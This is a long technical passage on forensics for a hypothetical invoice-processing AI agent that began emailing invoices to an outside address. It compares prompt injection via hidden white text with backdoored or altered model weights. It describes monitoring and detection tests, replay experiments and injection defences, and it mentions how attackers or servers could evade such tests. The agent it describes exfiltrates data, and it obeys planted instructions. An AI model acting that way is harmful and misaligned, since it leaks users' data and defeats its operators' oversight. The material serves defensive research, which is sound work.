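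Harmless differences between builds can also hide an attack. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could change up to about 0.2% of the weights by one step each without the changes standing out from ordinary variation. A targeted edit to another part of the model also evaded their statistical test. Tanveer's backdoor, described earlier, changed only about 0.0002% of the weights. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 0.2%, which applies to small changes scattered evenly over the file. Still, a rebuild that matches almost everywhere is weak reassurance. OpenSSF plans a signed statement that one model is a compressed version of another, but users will have to trust the signer unless someone repeats the compression.

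### When the check happens

A digest describes a file only as it was when somebody computed the digest. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. When a server starts, KServe usually downloads the weights from storage and does not check them against anything. Kliukovkin has proposed that the component that downloads the files also verify them, against either a digest fixed in the operator's configuration or a signature from an approved signer.

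For an investigator, the fixed digest has the advantage of detecting a switch from one signed release to another. If the hosting company had made such a switch to the invoice agent's model on 2 March, a signature check would have accepted the new model. The signature is more useful when the operator has no reliable digest. Either check adds little time if the program hashes the data as they arrive. In Kliukovkin's measurements, this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas rereading everything after the download added up to 53%.

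His design checks the files once, at startup. Another program with access to the same storage could change them between the check and their use. If only the model server restarts, it reads the stored files again without a new check. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will verify signatures immediately before loading a model. That would shorten the gap but would not protect the weights once they are in memory.

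### Changes in memory

The processor reads the weights from memory repeatedly while it writes an answer. Memory cells sometimes flip from 0 to 1 or back by accident, and attackers can cause flips deliberately. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepHammer, an attack that ruins a network's accuracy by flipping a chosen series of bits. Ordinary error-correcting codes are designed for accidental flips. An attacker who can write to memory may be able to update the code to match the altered data, so protection against tampering needs a secret key.

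SILK stores its checks in the weights. For a model with 4-bit weights, it divides the data into 256-byte units and hides 36 check bits in the lowest-order bits of each unit. It chooses the bits whose change does the least harm and adjusts later weights to compensate. The checks depend on a secret key and on the preceding units, so they also detect a unit that someone has moved or replaced with an old version.

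At the fastest setting, the chip starts computing with a unit once that unit's check and the next one have passed. It holds back the results until it has verified a longer code for the whole segment. SILK protects the model's intermediate values in a similar way, including the stored results for text the model has already read. Tampering with those stored results could change the model's later output even if the weights and the written context stayed the same.

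The protection adds little delay but requires a noticeable amount of extra hardware. For the 4-bit models tested, perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average. Reading all the weights of a model with 0.5 billion parameters took 0.41% longer, compared with 1.95% longer for a conventional design with separate codes. In a harder test, the delay was 2.4%. The checking circuits needed 28% more area than the conventional ones. Together with their memory, they took up a quarter of the accelerator's area. Qi and colleagues measured all this in simulated circuits, not on a manufactured chip.

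SILK depends on the chip and the software that embeds the checks being trustworthy. It does not address a malicious model that its owner has authorised, so it would protect a backdoored model just as it would a sound one. It also changes the weights, so a protected copy no longer matches the developer's digest, and the operator needs a separate record of how the copy was made.

### What hardware attestation adds

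A customer who rents a model server usually has to trust the hosting company about what is running on it. Hardware attestation can reduce this dependence by using a trusted execution environment, which Liu and Tsai define as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the statement covers the model file, the template and the inference program, the customer can compare it with the expected values without logging in to the server.

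The customer still has to know which values to expect, and the hardware can confirm which program ran but not whether that program is harmful. The checks may also cover too little. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches verify the model but not the complete environment in which it runs.

*TensorCommitments* proposes a mathematical alternative. The server sends a short code that commits it to the values computed inside the network, and the customer then asks for proofs at selected points. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to inference time for the server and 0.12% for the customer. A cheating server can escape detection if the customer happens to select the wrong points, and the check does not show where the model came from.

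Both methods have to be in place before an incident. Sharif, who drafted a proposal for attesting models from training to output, writes that no production system signs each output together with the model version that produced it. Without such a record, the hosting company cannot prove which weights generated the emails of 3 March.

### Checking the invoice agent

The IT team should first ask the hosting company not to restart the server. A restart reloads the weights from disk and would erase any change made only in memory. If the company can save the weights from memory, the team can compare them with a fresh set loaded from the same file by the same software. The software may rearrange weights as it loads them, so comparing them directly with the file could show differences even if nobody had tampered with them. If the server has already restarted since 3 March and the copying continued,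 a change made only in memory is an unlikely cause, unless someone repeated it.

Next, the team computes the digest of the model file that the server is using. If it matches the November digest while the agent is still trying to send copies, the team can rule out an edit to the stored file since installation as the cause. This includes an edit that an intruder made on 2 March and later reversed. The file could still contain a backdoor that was already there in November.

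In the earlier example, the team's odds were 4 to 1 for injection over altered weights. Suppose the team had thought that, if the weights were altered, the edit was equally likely to have happened before or after installation. The probability of a match is then about 1 under injection and 0.5 under altered weights, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 8 to 1. Altered weights could still explain the change in behaviour, but only if they contained an old backdoor whose trigger first appeared on 3 March.

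A mismatch would be strong evidence that someone replaced or edited the file, but it would not show that the change was malicious. The hosting company may have installed a newer version without mentioning it. To find out, the team would need the company's installation records and, if it kept a copy of the November download, a tensor-by-tensor comparison of the two files.

The team can check whether the volunteer's copy was originally faithful by downloading the developer's release, verifying its signature if there is one, and repeating the compression with the volunteer's settings. An exact match would show that the volunteer didn't alter the weights. If some tensors differ, the team should ask for the missing build details before drawing conclusions. It should also compare the chat template with the developer's, since the volunteer could have changed it before the team recorded its digest.

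The February update needs a separate check, because the inference program and its settings are not in the model file. The program's digest should have changed, since the hosting company changed the program on purpose, so it is more useful to compare the program with the software maker's published version. The company should also list any adapters, replacement templates or settings that it introduced. If the company refuses access to its machines, the team can still test the model through its interface.

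## Testing a served model for change through its interface

If the hosting company refuses access to its machines, the IT team can still send text to the model's programming interface, or API, and study the answers. Most customers of AI companies only ever have this kind of access. The answers can reveal quite small changes to the model, but only if the team has something to compare them with. This can be a baseline, meaning measurements taken before the agent's behaviour changed, or a reference model, meaning a copy of the weights that the team has reason to trust. With neither, the team can describe how the model behaves today but cannot tell whether it has changed.

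### Why identical requests get different answers

The comparison is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same request. Sampling is random, and the rounding errors described earlier vary with the server's load, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token.

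Successive requests may also run on different types of chip. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some parts of the network, and which parts it uses can depend on other customers' text. Special software can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware, but a customer cannot make the provider install it.

One different answer therefore doesn't prove that anything has changed. The customer has to collect several answers from before and after the suspected change and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, which is called a two-sample test.

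### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −0.51. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a test on these numbers in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send only the letter "x" as the prompt and request one token in reply. When they did this with GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated around steady averages. A lasting shift in the averages would suggest that something had changed.

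For each token i that appears in any of the answers, let aᵢ be its average log-probability before and bᵢ its average afterwards. With n different tokens, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

APIs return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some answers. The test then assigns it the lowest log-probability in that answer, because the missing token's true value cannot be higher.

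The customer then runs a permutation test. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute S, and repeat the random split many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If the model has not changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the real S should be typical of the values from the random splits.

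Suppose a customer has four answers from February and four from March, and only two tokens appear in them:

| | February | Average | March | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.57, −0.59 | −0.585 |
| Token B | −1.20, −1.18, −1.21, −1.19 | −1.195 | −1.08, −1.06, −1.09, −1.07 | −1.075 |

The averages differ by 0.08 and 0.12, so S is 0.10. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into a first and a second group of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.10, because every other split mixes February with March. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet the probability of token A has only fallen from about 60% to 56%, a change nobody would notice from reading the model's replies.

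### How small a change the test detects

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further on ordinary conversations, for 1 to 512 steps. In others, they added random noise to the weights or set some weights to zero.

They compared their test with two others. The first gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares its accuracy on each. The second is Model Equality Testing, an earlier method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that needs only text. It takes two sets of answers and compares whole answers in pairs, counting the positions where their tokens differ and converting the counts into similarities. It then adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the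 sets. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.40 within the sets and 0.35 between them, the result is 0.10. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

| Test | Score on TinyChange | Cost of testing hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The score is the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. Log-probability tracking can also detect some much smaller changes than Model Equality Testing can. It scored at least 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand deleted, whereas Model Equality Testing reached that score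 only with half the weights deleted.

All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. This weakness matters because an adapter is a convenient way to add a backdoor. However, the experimenters trained very gently, and an attacker who continued until a backdoor worked would probably change the model more.

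Since each test costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could also monitor 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold and still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another monitoring system and reports large differences in behaviour between providers of the same model, and within single providers.

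### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter, only 164 returned log-probabilities. Customers of the others have only text to work with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test for this situation. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are tied or almost tied.

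Such prompts are useful because the model's token scores are divided by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and a small alteration of the weights raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, and a customer would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. If the first token had already led by a full point, the model would have chosen it practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the alteration.

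Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. With two tokens, their measure of how much one answer reveals about a small change reduces to

p(1 − p) δ² / T²

where p is the probability of the first token, T is the temperature and δ is the amount by which the alteration shifts the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the measure grows without limit as T falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², and the measure falls to zero. At T = 0.1 it is 25δ² for a tie and about 0.0045δ² for a gap of one point.

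Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store scores with limited precision, and noise in serving blurs near-ties. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline. A later check takes three new answers per prompt. If the model has changed, a prompt that used to get a mixture of answers usually gets the same single token each time.

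Using five prompts guards against false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, all five will do so only about once in a thousand checks.

On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at a similar price and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

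The experimenters found border inputs on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

A customer has to find the border inputs before the change. Different models share hardly any border inputs, and providers of the same model share only some. A prompt that was a border input at one provider had 2.4 times the odds of being one at another provider of that model, compared with other prompts. Searching for border inputs on a trusted copy after an incident would therefore be a poor substitute for a baseline from the endpoint itself.

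### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

A customer who has no baseline can use a reference model if the weights are public. The main method in *DiFR*, called Token-DiFR, checks a provider's answer token by token against a trusted copy. It uses the fact that many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each score, scaled by the temperature, and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, and anyone with the same seed and the same program can reproduce them. The check works as follows:

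1. The provider answers a prompt using a seed that the customer knows.
2. The customer feeds the prompt and the whole answer to the trusted copy in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again.
3. At each position, the customer adds the same random numbers to the copy's scores and finds the token that the copy would have picked.
4. The customer subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of the copy's token, caps very large differences and averages the results.

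When the two tokens agree, the difference is zero. Rounding can make them disagree only when their totals are close, such as 12.31 and 12.30. That adds just 0.01, so rounding can't explain a difference of 5. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched.

Token-DiFR could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the uncompressed original almost perfectly after about 300 tokens. Detecting milder compression of the model's stored intermediate values took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The method was less reliable when the experimenters accepted several types of hardware as normal. Under that condition, the basic score could not reliably detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, even with 10,000 tokens. One widely used inference program running the correct model deviated from the reference about as much as mild compression did,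 so the customer has to decide how much deviation to accept.

To use Token-DiFR, a customer needs the weights, their number format, the chat template, the sampling program and its settings, and the seed. The seed is unnecessary at temperature zero, so customers can already check many open-weight endpoints at that setting. But a provider could cheat by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

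*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does not need a seed. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers using the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks indicates a difference. According to *DiFR*, this test does not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

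| Test | What the API must return | What the customer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier log-probabilities for the same prompt |
| B3IT | One token of text at the lowest temperature | Earlier answers to the same border inputs |
| Model Equality Testing | Whole answers | Earlier answers, or answers from a trusted copy |
| Rank-based test | Whole answers | Answers from a trusted copy |
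| Token-DiFR | Answers with a known seed or at temperature zero | A trusted copy with the same settings |

### If the test finds a change

If the customer sends the test prompts straight to the model, a prompt injection cannot explain a change in the answers, because the prompts contain no emails, documents or stored notes. The agent's own software may add notes from memory to any prompts that pass through it, and a planted note could then change the answers.

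Altered weights are only one of many possible causes of a detected change. Chauvin and colleagues designed log-probability tracking to detect any systematic change, including a new system prompt, heavier compression, different chips and new inference software. Such changes have caused problems in practice. Both of their papers mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt, and the later paper also mentions serving bugs that degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude.

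A small audit in *DiFR* shows how easily a customer could mistake a different chat template for altered weights. In November 2025, the experimenters sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and replayed the answers on their own copy of the model. Two providers' scores were consistent with the number formats they advertised, and the other three deviated more. Two of those three were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their deviation.

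Unrelated changes are also common. The 37 suspected changes in the monitoring study amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 25% chance of at least one change in the four months between November and early March. If the invoice agent's misconduct came from an injection, the IT team might still get a positive result about a quarter of the time. Even if altered weights always gave a positive result, that result would multiply the odds of altered weights by at most four. The earlier odds were 4 to 1 for injection, so the two causes would at best become equally likely. The February software update weakens the evidence further because it gives the team another reason to expect a change.

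A customer can often narrow down the cause of a change. Regular monitoring shows roughly when the change happened, and the customer can compare that time with the provider's changelog and the start of the misconduct. The pattern of the change can also help. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because someone had modified the tokenizer.

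A customer with a trusted copy can also make one known change to it at a time, such as using a newer inference program or an older template, and see which version reproduces the served model's answers. In its audit, *DiFR* similarly measured how far three compressed versions of Llama deviated from the original. A match shows that the known change is enough to explain the answers, but a small backdoor could also be present.

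### If the test finds nothing

A negative result is good evidence against a broad change since the baseline, such as a different model or heavy retraining, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor. Log-probability tracking can use an unrelated prompt like "x" because fine-tuning and compression typically affect all the weights, and therefore the answers to all sorts of prompts. An attacker can change the weights more selectively. Tanveer's small edit, described earlier, did not change the top-ranked token anywhere in eight ordinary prompts. It may still have shifted the probabilities slightly, which could change the top-ranked token on a prompt where two tokens are nearly tied.

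The mathematics behind B3IT does not close this gap, because the proof requires that the alteration shift the tied tokens' scores relative to each other. Chauvin and colleagues show that almost every random alteration does so, but an attacker doesn't choose alterations at random and may train the model specifically to keep its ordinary answers the same. If δ is zero for a prompt, the customer cannot detect the change with that prompt at any temperature. If δ is small but not zero, more answers help, but the customer needs four times as many to halve the noise in an average.

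Published experiments do not establish how often these tests detect backdoors. Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes they want to detect, but none of the altered models in TinyChange contains one. The experiments with B3IT used the same kinds of alteration, and those in *DiFR* used compression, wrong settings and sampling bugs. Zhu and colleagues included models with harmful fine-tuning, which is closer to an attack, but detecting it would not show that the test can find behaviour that appears only with one rare trigger.

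*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) did use backdoored models. Its method feeds each answer back as the next prompt, which is meant to make the text drift towards patterns from the poisoned training data. The method tests a single model for a backdoor and is not designed to detect a change between two versions.

Better prompts may improve the chances of detecting a change. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, use the internal values of a trusted copy to select prompts whose answers are especially sensitive to tampering. For the invoice agent, ordinary invoices are also more likely than the letter "x" to contain a trigger. But if the trigger is the name of a supplier that first wrote on 3 March, no test from November will contain it. The team could add prompts naming the suppliers on the 23 copied invoices. These new prompts have no baseline,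 so the team would need to compare the answers with those of a trusted copy.

A provider, or an intruder who controls the server, could also recognise the test and answer it with the original model. A fixed one-letter prompt sent every hour is easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid conspicuous queries, and the IT team could mix its test prompts with ordinary invoices.

### Using the answers from November

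The invoice agent's team has no old log-probabilities and never looked for border inputs, but it did keep the model's answers to 200 test invoices. To compare new answers with these, it should send exactly the same text as in November, including the old system prompt. The operator changed that prompt in January, so using the new one would make the test detect the operator's own edit. The temperature and other settings must match too.

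The team also needs to know how much the model's answers vary today. It could send the 200 invoices 19 times, which gives 20 sets of answers including the one from November. For each set, it counts how often the answers differ from those in the other sets. If the model and its software have not changed, each set is equally likely to differ the most, so the probability that the November set does is 0.05. The team should spread the runs over several days, because runs from one afternoon may share the same chips and server load, which could make their answers vary less than usual.

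If the November set does not stand out, the value of that result depends on how often the test would detect a real alteration. As before, we assume that any alteration was equally likely to have happened before or after installation. The test cannot detect an alteration from before November, because the baseline would contain it too. If the test detects 90% of later alterations, a negative result has a probability of 0.95 under injection and about 0.53 under altered weights, so the odds for injection rise from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If it detects only 10% of them, which may be closer to the truth for a narrow backdoor, the odds rise only to 4.1 to 1.

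If the November set stands out, the February update is an obvious possible cause. The team can run a trusted copy of the model file with the software versions from before and after the update, and check whether the difference matches the one it found through the API. For a test that does not rely on the November answers, the team can replay new answers at temperature zero with Token-DiFR. For this test, the trusted copy must have the same compression as the served model, because a comparison with the developer's full-precision weights would mainly detect the volunteer's compression.

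## Re-running the agent with its weights and its context exchanged

File checks and tests through the interface can show that a model has changed, but not that the change made the agent copy invoices. To find out whether it did, the IT team can run the agent again from its records of 3 March, which is called a replay, and change one thing at a time. An ablation removes one part of the context to see whether the behaviour stops. Combining replay and ablation gives four conditions: the served weights or a reference model, each with the context of the incident or a cleaned version of it.

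### What to preserve

A replay needs everything that could have affected the original run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The tool follows a rule from software debugging: record every input that can vary, and treat the model's own output as the only part that stays random. For the invoice agent, the team needs:

- The exact context before each model call, including the tool descriptions. Copying an email by hand could lose hidden text.
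- A snapshot of the memory store from before the run, because the agent may have edited its notes since.
- The result of every tool call, because the mailbox and the ledger have changed since 3 March.
- The model file, the serving stack with all its settings and, if the server logged it, the random seed.

Because of the serving noise described earlier, even a complete record does not guarantee an identical run. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports occasional differences at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Shah found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. His tool reports how often a replay produces the same action as the original, and the IT team should measure this rate before comparing anything else.

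To estimate how often the agent copies an invoice, the team needs a new seed for each run. If the server is deterministic, repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result.

### Four cells of 100 runs

Suppose the email with one of the 23 copied invoices contains a line in white text about sending copies to the outside address. (The next section covers how to find such a passage.) The incident context includes this line, and the cleaned context replaces it with a neutral sentence of similar length. For its reference model, the team compresses the developer's release itself. The team runs both models with the same template, inference program and settings, so that only the weights differ. If the team suspects the template, it can exchange the template in a separate test.

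Every run starts just after the agent has opened the email, before the model has written anything in response to it. A later start could spoil the comparison, because the served model may already have written that it intends to send a copy, and the reference model might continue that plan. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in *CausalArmor*. When they removed the injected text but kept the agent's earlier reasoning, attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases on average, compared with 0.29% when they removed the reasoning too.

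The table shows invented results. Each number is how many of 100 runs proposed an email to the outside address.

| Served, incident | Served, clean | Reference, incident | Reference, clean | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0 | 35 | 0 | Injection |
| 38 | 36 | 0 | 0 | A change in the weights that acts without the passage |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A triggered backdoor, or a served model that obeys injections more readily |
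| 38 | 36 | 35 | 37 | A cause that both models or both contexts share |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Something missing from the replay |

If the results are 38, 0, 35, 0, the passage makes both models copy the invoice at about the same rate, so the misconduct doesn't require altered weights in the served copy. If they are 38, 36, 0, 0, the served model copies the invoice with or without the passage, and the reference model never does. This suggests an unconditional change in the weights. But the real agent copied only 5.6% of invoices, so the team should also replay some invoices it handled normally. If the served model doesn't copy those, the trigger may be elsewhere in the incident context, such as in the supplier's name.

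If the counts are 38, 0, 0, 0, copying requires both the served weights and the passage. The passage may contain a trigger, or it may be an ordinary injection that the reference model does not follow. A later section explains how to distinguish the two. If the counts are 38, 36, 35, 37, the cause might be a line in the system prompt that the team left in both contexts, such as the finance colleague's request to copy the auditor.

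The interaction measures how much the effect of the passage depends on the weights:

I = (p_SI − p_SC) − (p_RI − p_RC)

Here p is the share of runs with a copy, S and R stand for the served and reference models, and the subscripts I and C stand for the incident and clean contexts. For 38, 0, 35, 0, the interaction is (0.38 − 0) − (0.35 − 0) = 0.03. For 38, 36, 0, 0, it is 0.02, and for 38, 0, 0, 0, it is 0.38.

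The variance of each estimate is the sum of the variances of its four cells, and a share p from n runs has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. For 38, 0, 35, 0, this gives a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.16, so the difference between 38 and 35 could easily be chance. For 38, 0, 0, 0, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.48. A result of 38, 0, 10, 0 would be an intermediate case, in which the passage works on both models but works more often on the served one.

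### What zero copies in 100 runs can show

If the true rate of copying is p, the probability of no copies in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3/n

After 100 runs without a copy, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The agent handles about 46 invoices a day, so a 3% rate would mean more than one copy a day. The team would need about 3,000 runs without a copy to reduce the upper bound to 0.1%.

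*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for its defence against injection. It reports no successful attacks in 949 test cases and gives an upper limit of 0.39% on the attack success rate. The formula gives 0.32% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas the paper uses a two-sided interval.

The bound also applies only to the context that the team replayed. A hundred runs with one email provide little evidence about the other 22 copied invoices, so the team should repeat the experiment on several of them, with fewer runs each if necessary.

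### When removing a passage removes a trigger

Ablation alone can make a backdoor look like an injection. Suppose the line of white text contains a phrase that activates a backdoor in the served weights. Deleting the line removes the trigger, so the number of copies falls from 38 to 0, just as it would if the line were an injection. A team that tested only the served model would blame the email, delete it and keep the backdoored weights.

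The reference model exposes this mistake only if it lacks the same backdoor. If the developer trained on poisoned data, the team's own compression of the release contains the backdoor too, and the result could be 38, 0, 35, 0, as for an injection. The reference model can therefore show that the behaviour can occur without anyone altering the weights after release, but not that the release was clean. The earlier check for the outside address anywhere in the context helps here too.

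The choice of reference model also determines which alteration the team can detect. If the team kept the file it downloaded in November, it can run that file too. Suppose the November file copies invoices in the incident context and the team's own compression of the developer's release does not. The difference then arose before installation, and the volunteer's copy is the most likely source.

Most published methods that re-run an agent change only its context. He and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the attacker cannot modify the weights. These methods can be good at finding injections, but they cannot rule out a triggered backdoor.

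### Counterfactual Composition Testing

Counterfactual Composition Testing, the method by which Ahad and colleagues look for a planted document in the shared store, asks whether the violation would have happened without a given document. It works as follows:

1. Run the system several times with the complete store and take a majority vote on whether it breaks the rule. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Rank the stored documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
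3. Remove the highest-ranked document, run the system again and take another majority vote.
4. If the violation has stopped, report that document as the cause. Otherwise put it back and try the next one.
5. If no single removal stops the violation, report that the test found no cause.

The ranking saves time because the planted documents had to reach all three agents to do the most harm, so the agents retrieved them often. Without that advantage, a store of 91 documents could require 276 runs at three runs per vote.

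The experimenters tested the method on 25 attacks and 14 benign scenarios. In one attack the violation did not recur even with the complete store, which left 24 informative cases. The method identified the planted document in 21 of them (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in the benign scenarios. A rival method based on the documents' content found none of the planted documents.

These samples are small. With 21 successes in 24 cases, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 68% to 97%. Zero false alarms in 14 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The experimenters also ran six rounds of the evaluation, during which they increased the number of trials for some models and replaced one document. They report the last round as definitive. Across all six, the method identified between 76% and 84% of the 25 attacks and raised at most one false alarm per round.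 Adjusting a method on the same cases used to test it tends to make the result look better.

If a benign scenario contains no violation, the method stops at the first step and never attributes a violation to a document. Violations with causes other than injection would be a harder test. All 25 attacks were injections, so the experiment does not show how the method performs on altered weights. It should report no cause if the altered weights cause the violation regardless of context, but it would name the document that contains the trigger if the weights have a triggered backdoor.

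In the three missed cases, gpt-oss-20b continued to include patient identifiers after the experimenters removed the planted document. They attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the store from earlier reports. Misconduct that continues after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the weights were altered.

The majority vote works well when the agent misbehaves almost every time, but less well for the invoice agent. If a single run has a 38% chance of copying the invoice, at least two of three runs will do so only 32% of the time, so the test would usually stop at the first step without detecting any misbehaviour. If the chance were 60%, removing a harmless document would appear to stop the copying 35% of the time, and the test would wrongly identify that document as the cause. For an agent that misbehaves only sometimes, the team should compare rates over many runs.

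### Causal Agent Replay

An investigator also needs to know where in the run the agent went wrong. The agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent includes an instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. Blaming the tool call would be a mistake, because the agent had already made the decision.

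Causal Agent Replay offers five ways to change a recorded run. The investigator can let the model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the context, or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. The four-cell experiment combines the last two changes.

To find the decisive step, the tool keeps all earlier actions as they were, lets the model choose again at one step, and continues the run many times from there. It then calculates how much less often the bad outcome occurs. An unimportant early step can appear to matter, because choosing again there also changes everything that follows. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference.

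Suppose the invoice agent avoids sending the copy in 62 of 100 runs when it is re-run from just after it opened the email, but in none when it is re-run from just before it writes to the outside address. By that later step the agent has already committed to sending the copy, so the runs in all four cells should start no later than just after the email was opened.

The evidence for the tool is still limited. Shah tested it on small artificial models in which he had planted the cause, and it found the correct step. His demonstrations used mocked tools, and he excludes real tools with side effects. Finding the step also doesn't show whether the weights or the context caused the decision.

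### Defences that re-run the agent before it acts

Three recent defences apply the same idea while the agent is working. Before the agent takes a risky action, they test whether it would still take that action if outside text had less influence. All three were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with instructions planted in the tool results.

| | AttriGuard | CausalArmor | AgentSentry |
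|---|---|---|---|
| When it tests | Before each tool call | Before risky actions, such as sending a message | After each tool result |
| What it changes | Rewrites all outside text to weaken any commands | Removes the user's request and each outside passage, one at a time | Replaces the user's request, removes commands from the tool result, or does both |
| Which model it runs | The agent's own | A smaller substitute | The agent's own |
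| Attack success in its designers' tests | 0% for fixed attacks, 6.6% and 9.8% for adaptive ones | 3.7% for an adaptive attacker | 0 of 949 for each of three models |

AttriGuard rewrites structured data as plain sentences and commands as descriptions of what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. It then gives the model the rewritten text together with the agent's original past actions. It keeps those actions fixed because two runs of the same agent can diverge for harmless reasons, and later differences would then be weak evidence of the text's effect. If the model no longer proposes an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

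With the two models in the main comparison, none of the 882 attack cases succeeded against AttriGuard under any of four fixed attack styles. He et al. then let a program adapt its attacks to the defence, with up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. In every successful attack, the attacker's goal looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so a plain hint was enough and the defence had no command to weaken.

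CausalArmor measures the influence of a passage X on a proposed action Y in a context C by

Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

and divides the result by the number of tokens in Y. Suppose a 20-token email call has a probability of 0.38 with the white text and 0.0019 without it. The probability is 200 times higher with the text, so Δ is about 5.3, or 0.26 per token. If removing the user's request lowers the probability only from 0.38 to 0.30, the request's influence is about 0.01 per token. The passage has far more influence than the request, so CausalArmor would rewrite it and have the agent choose again.

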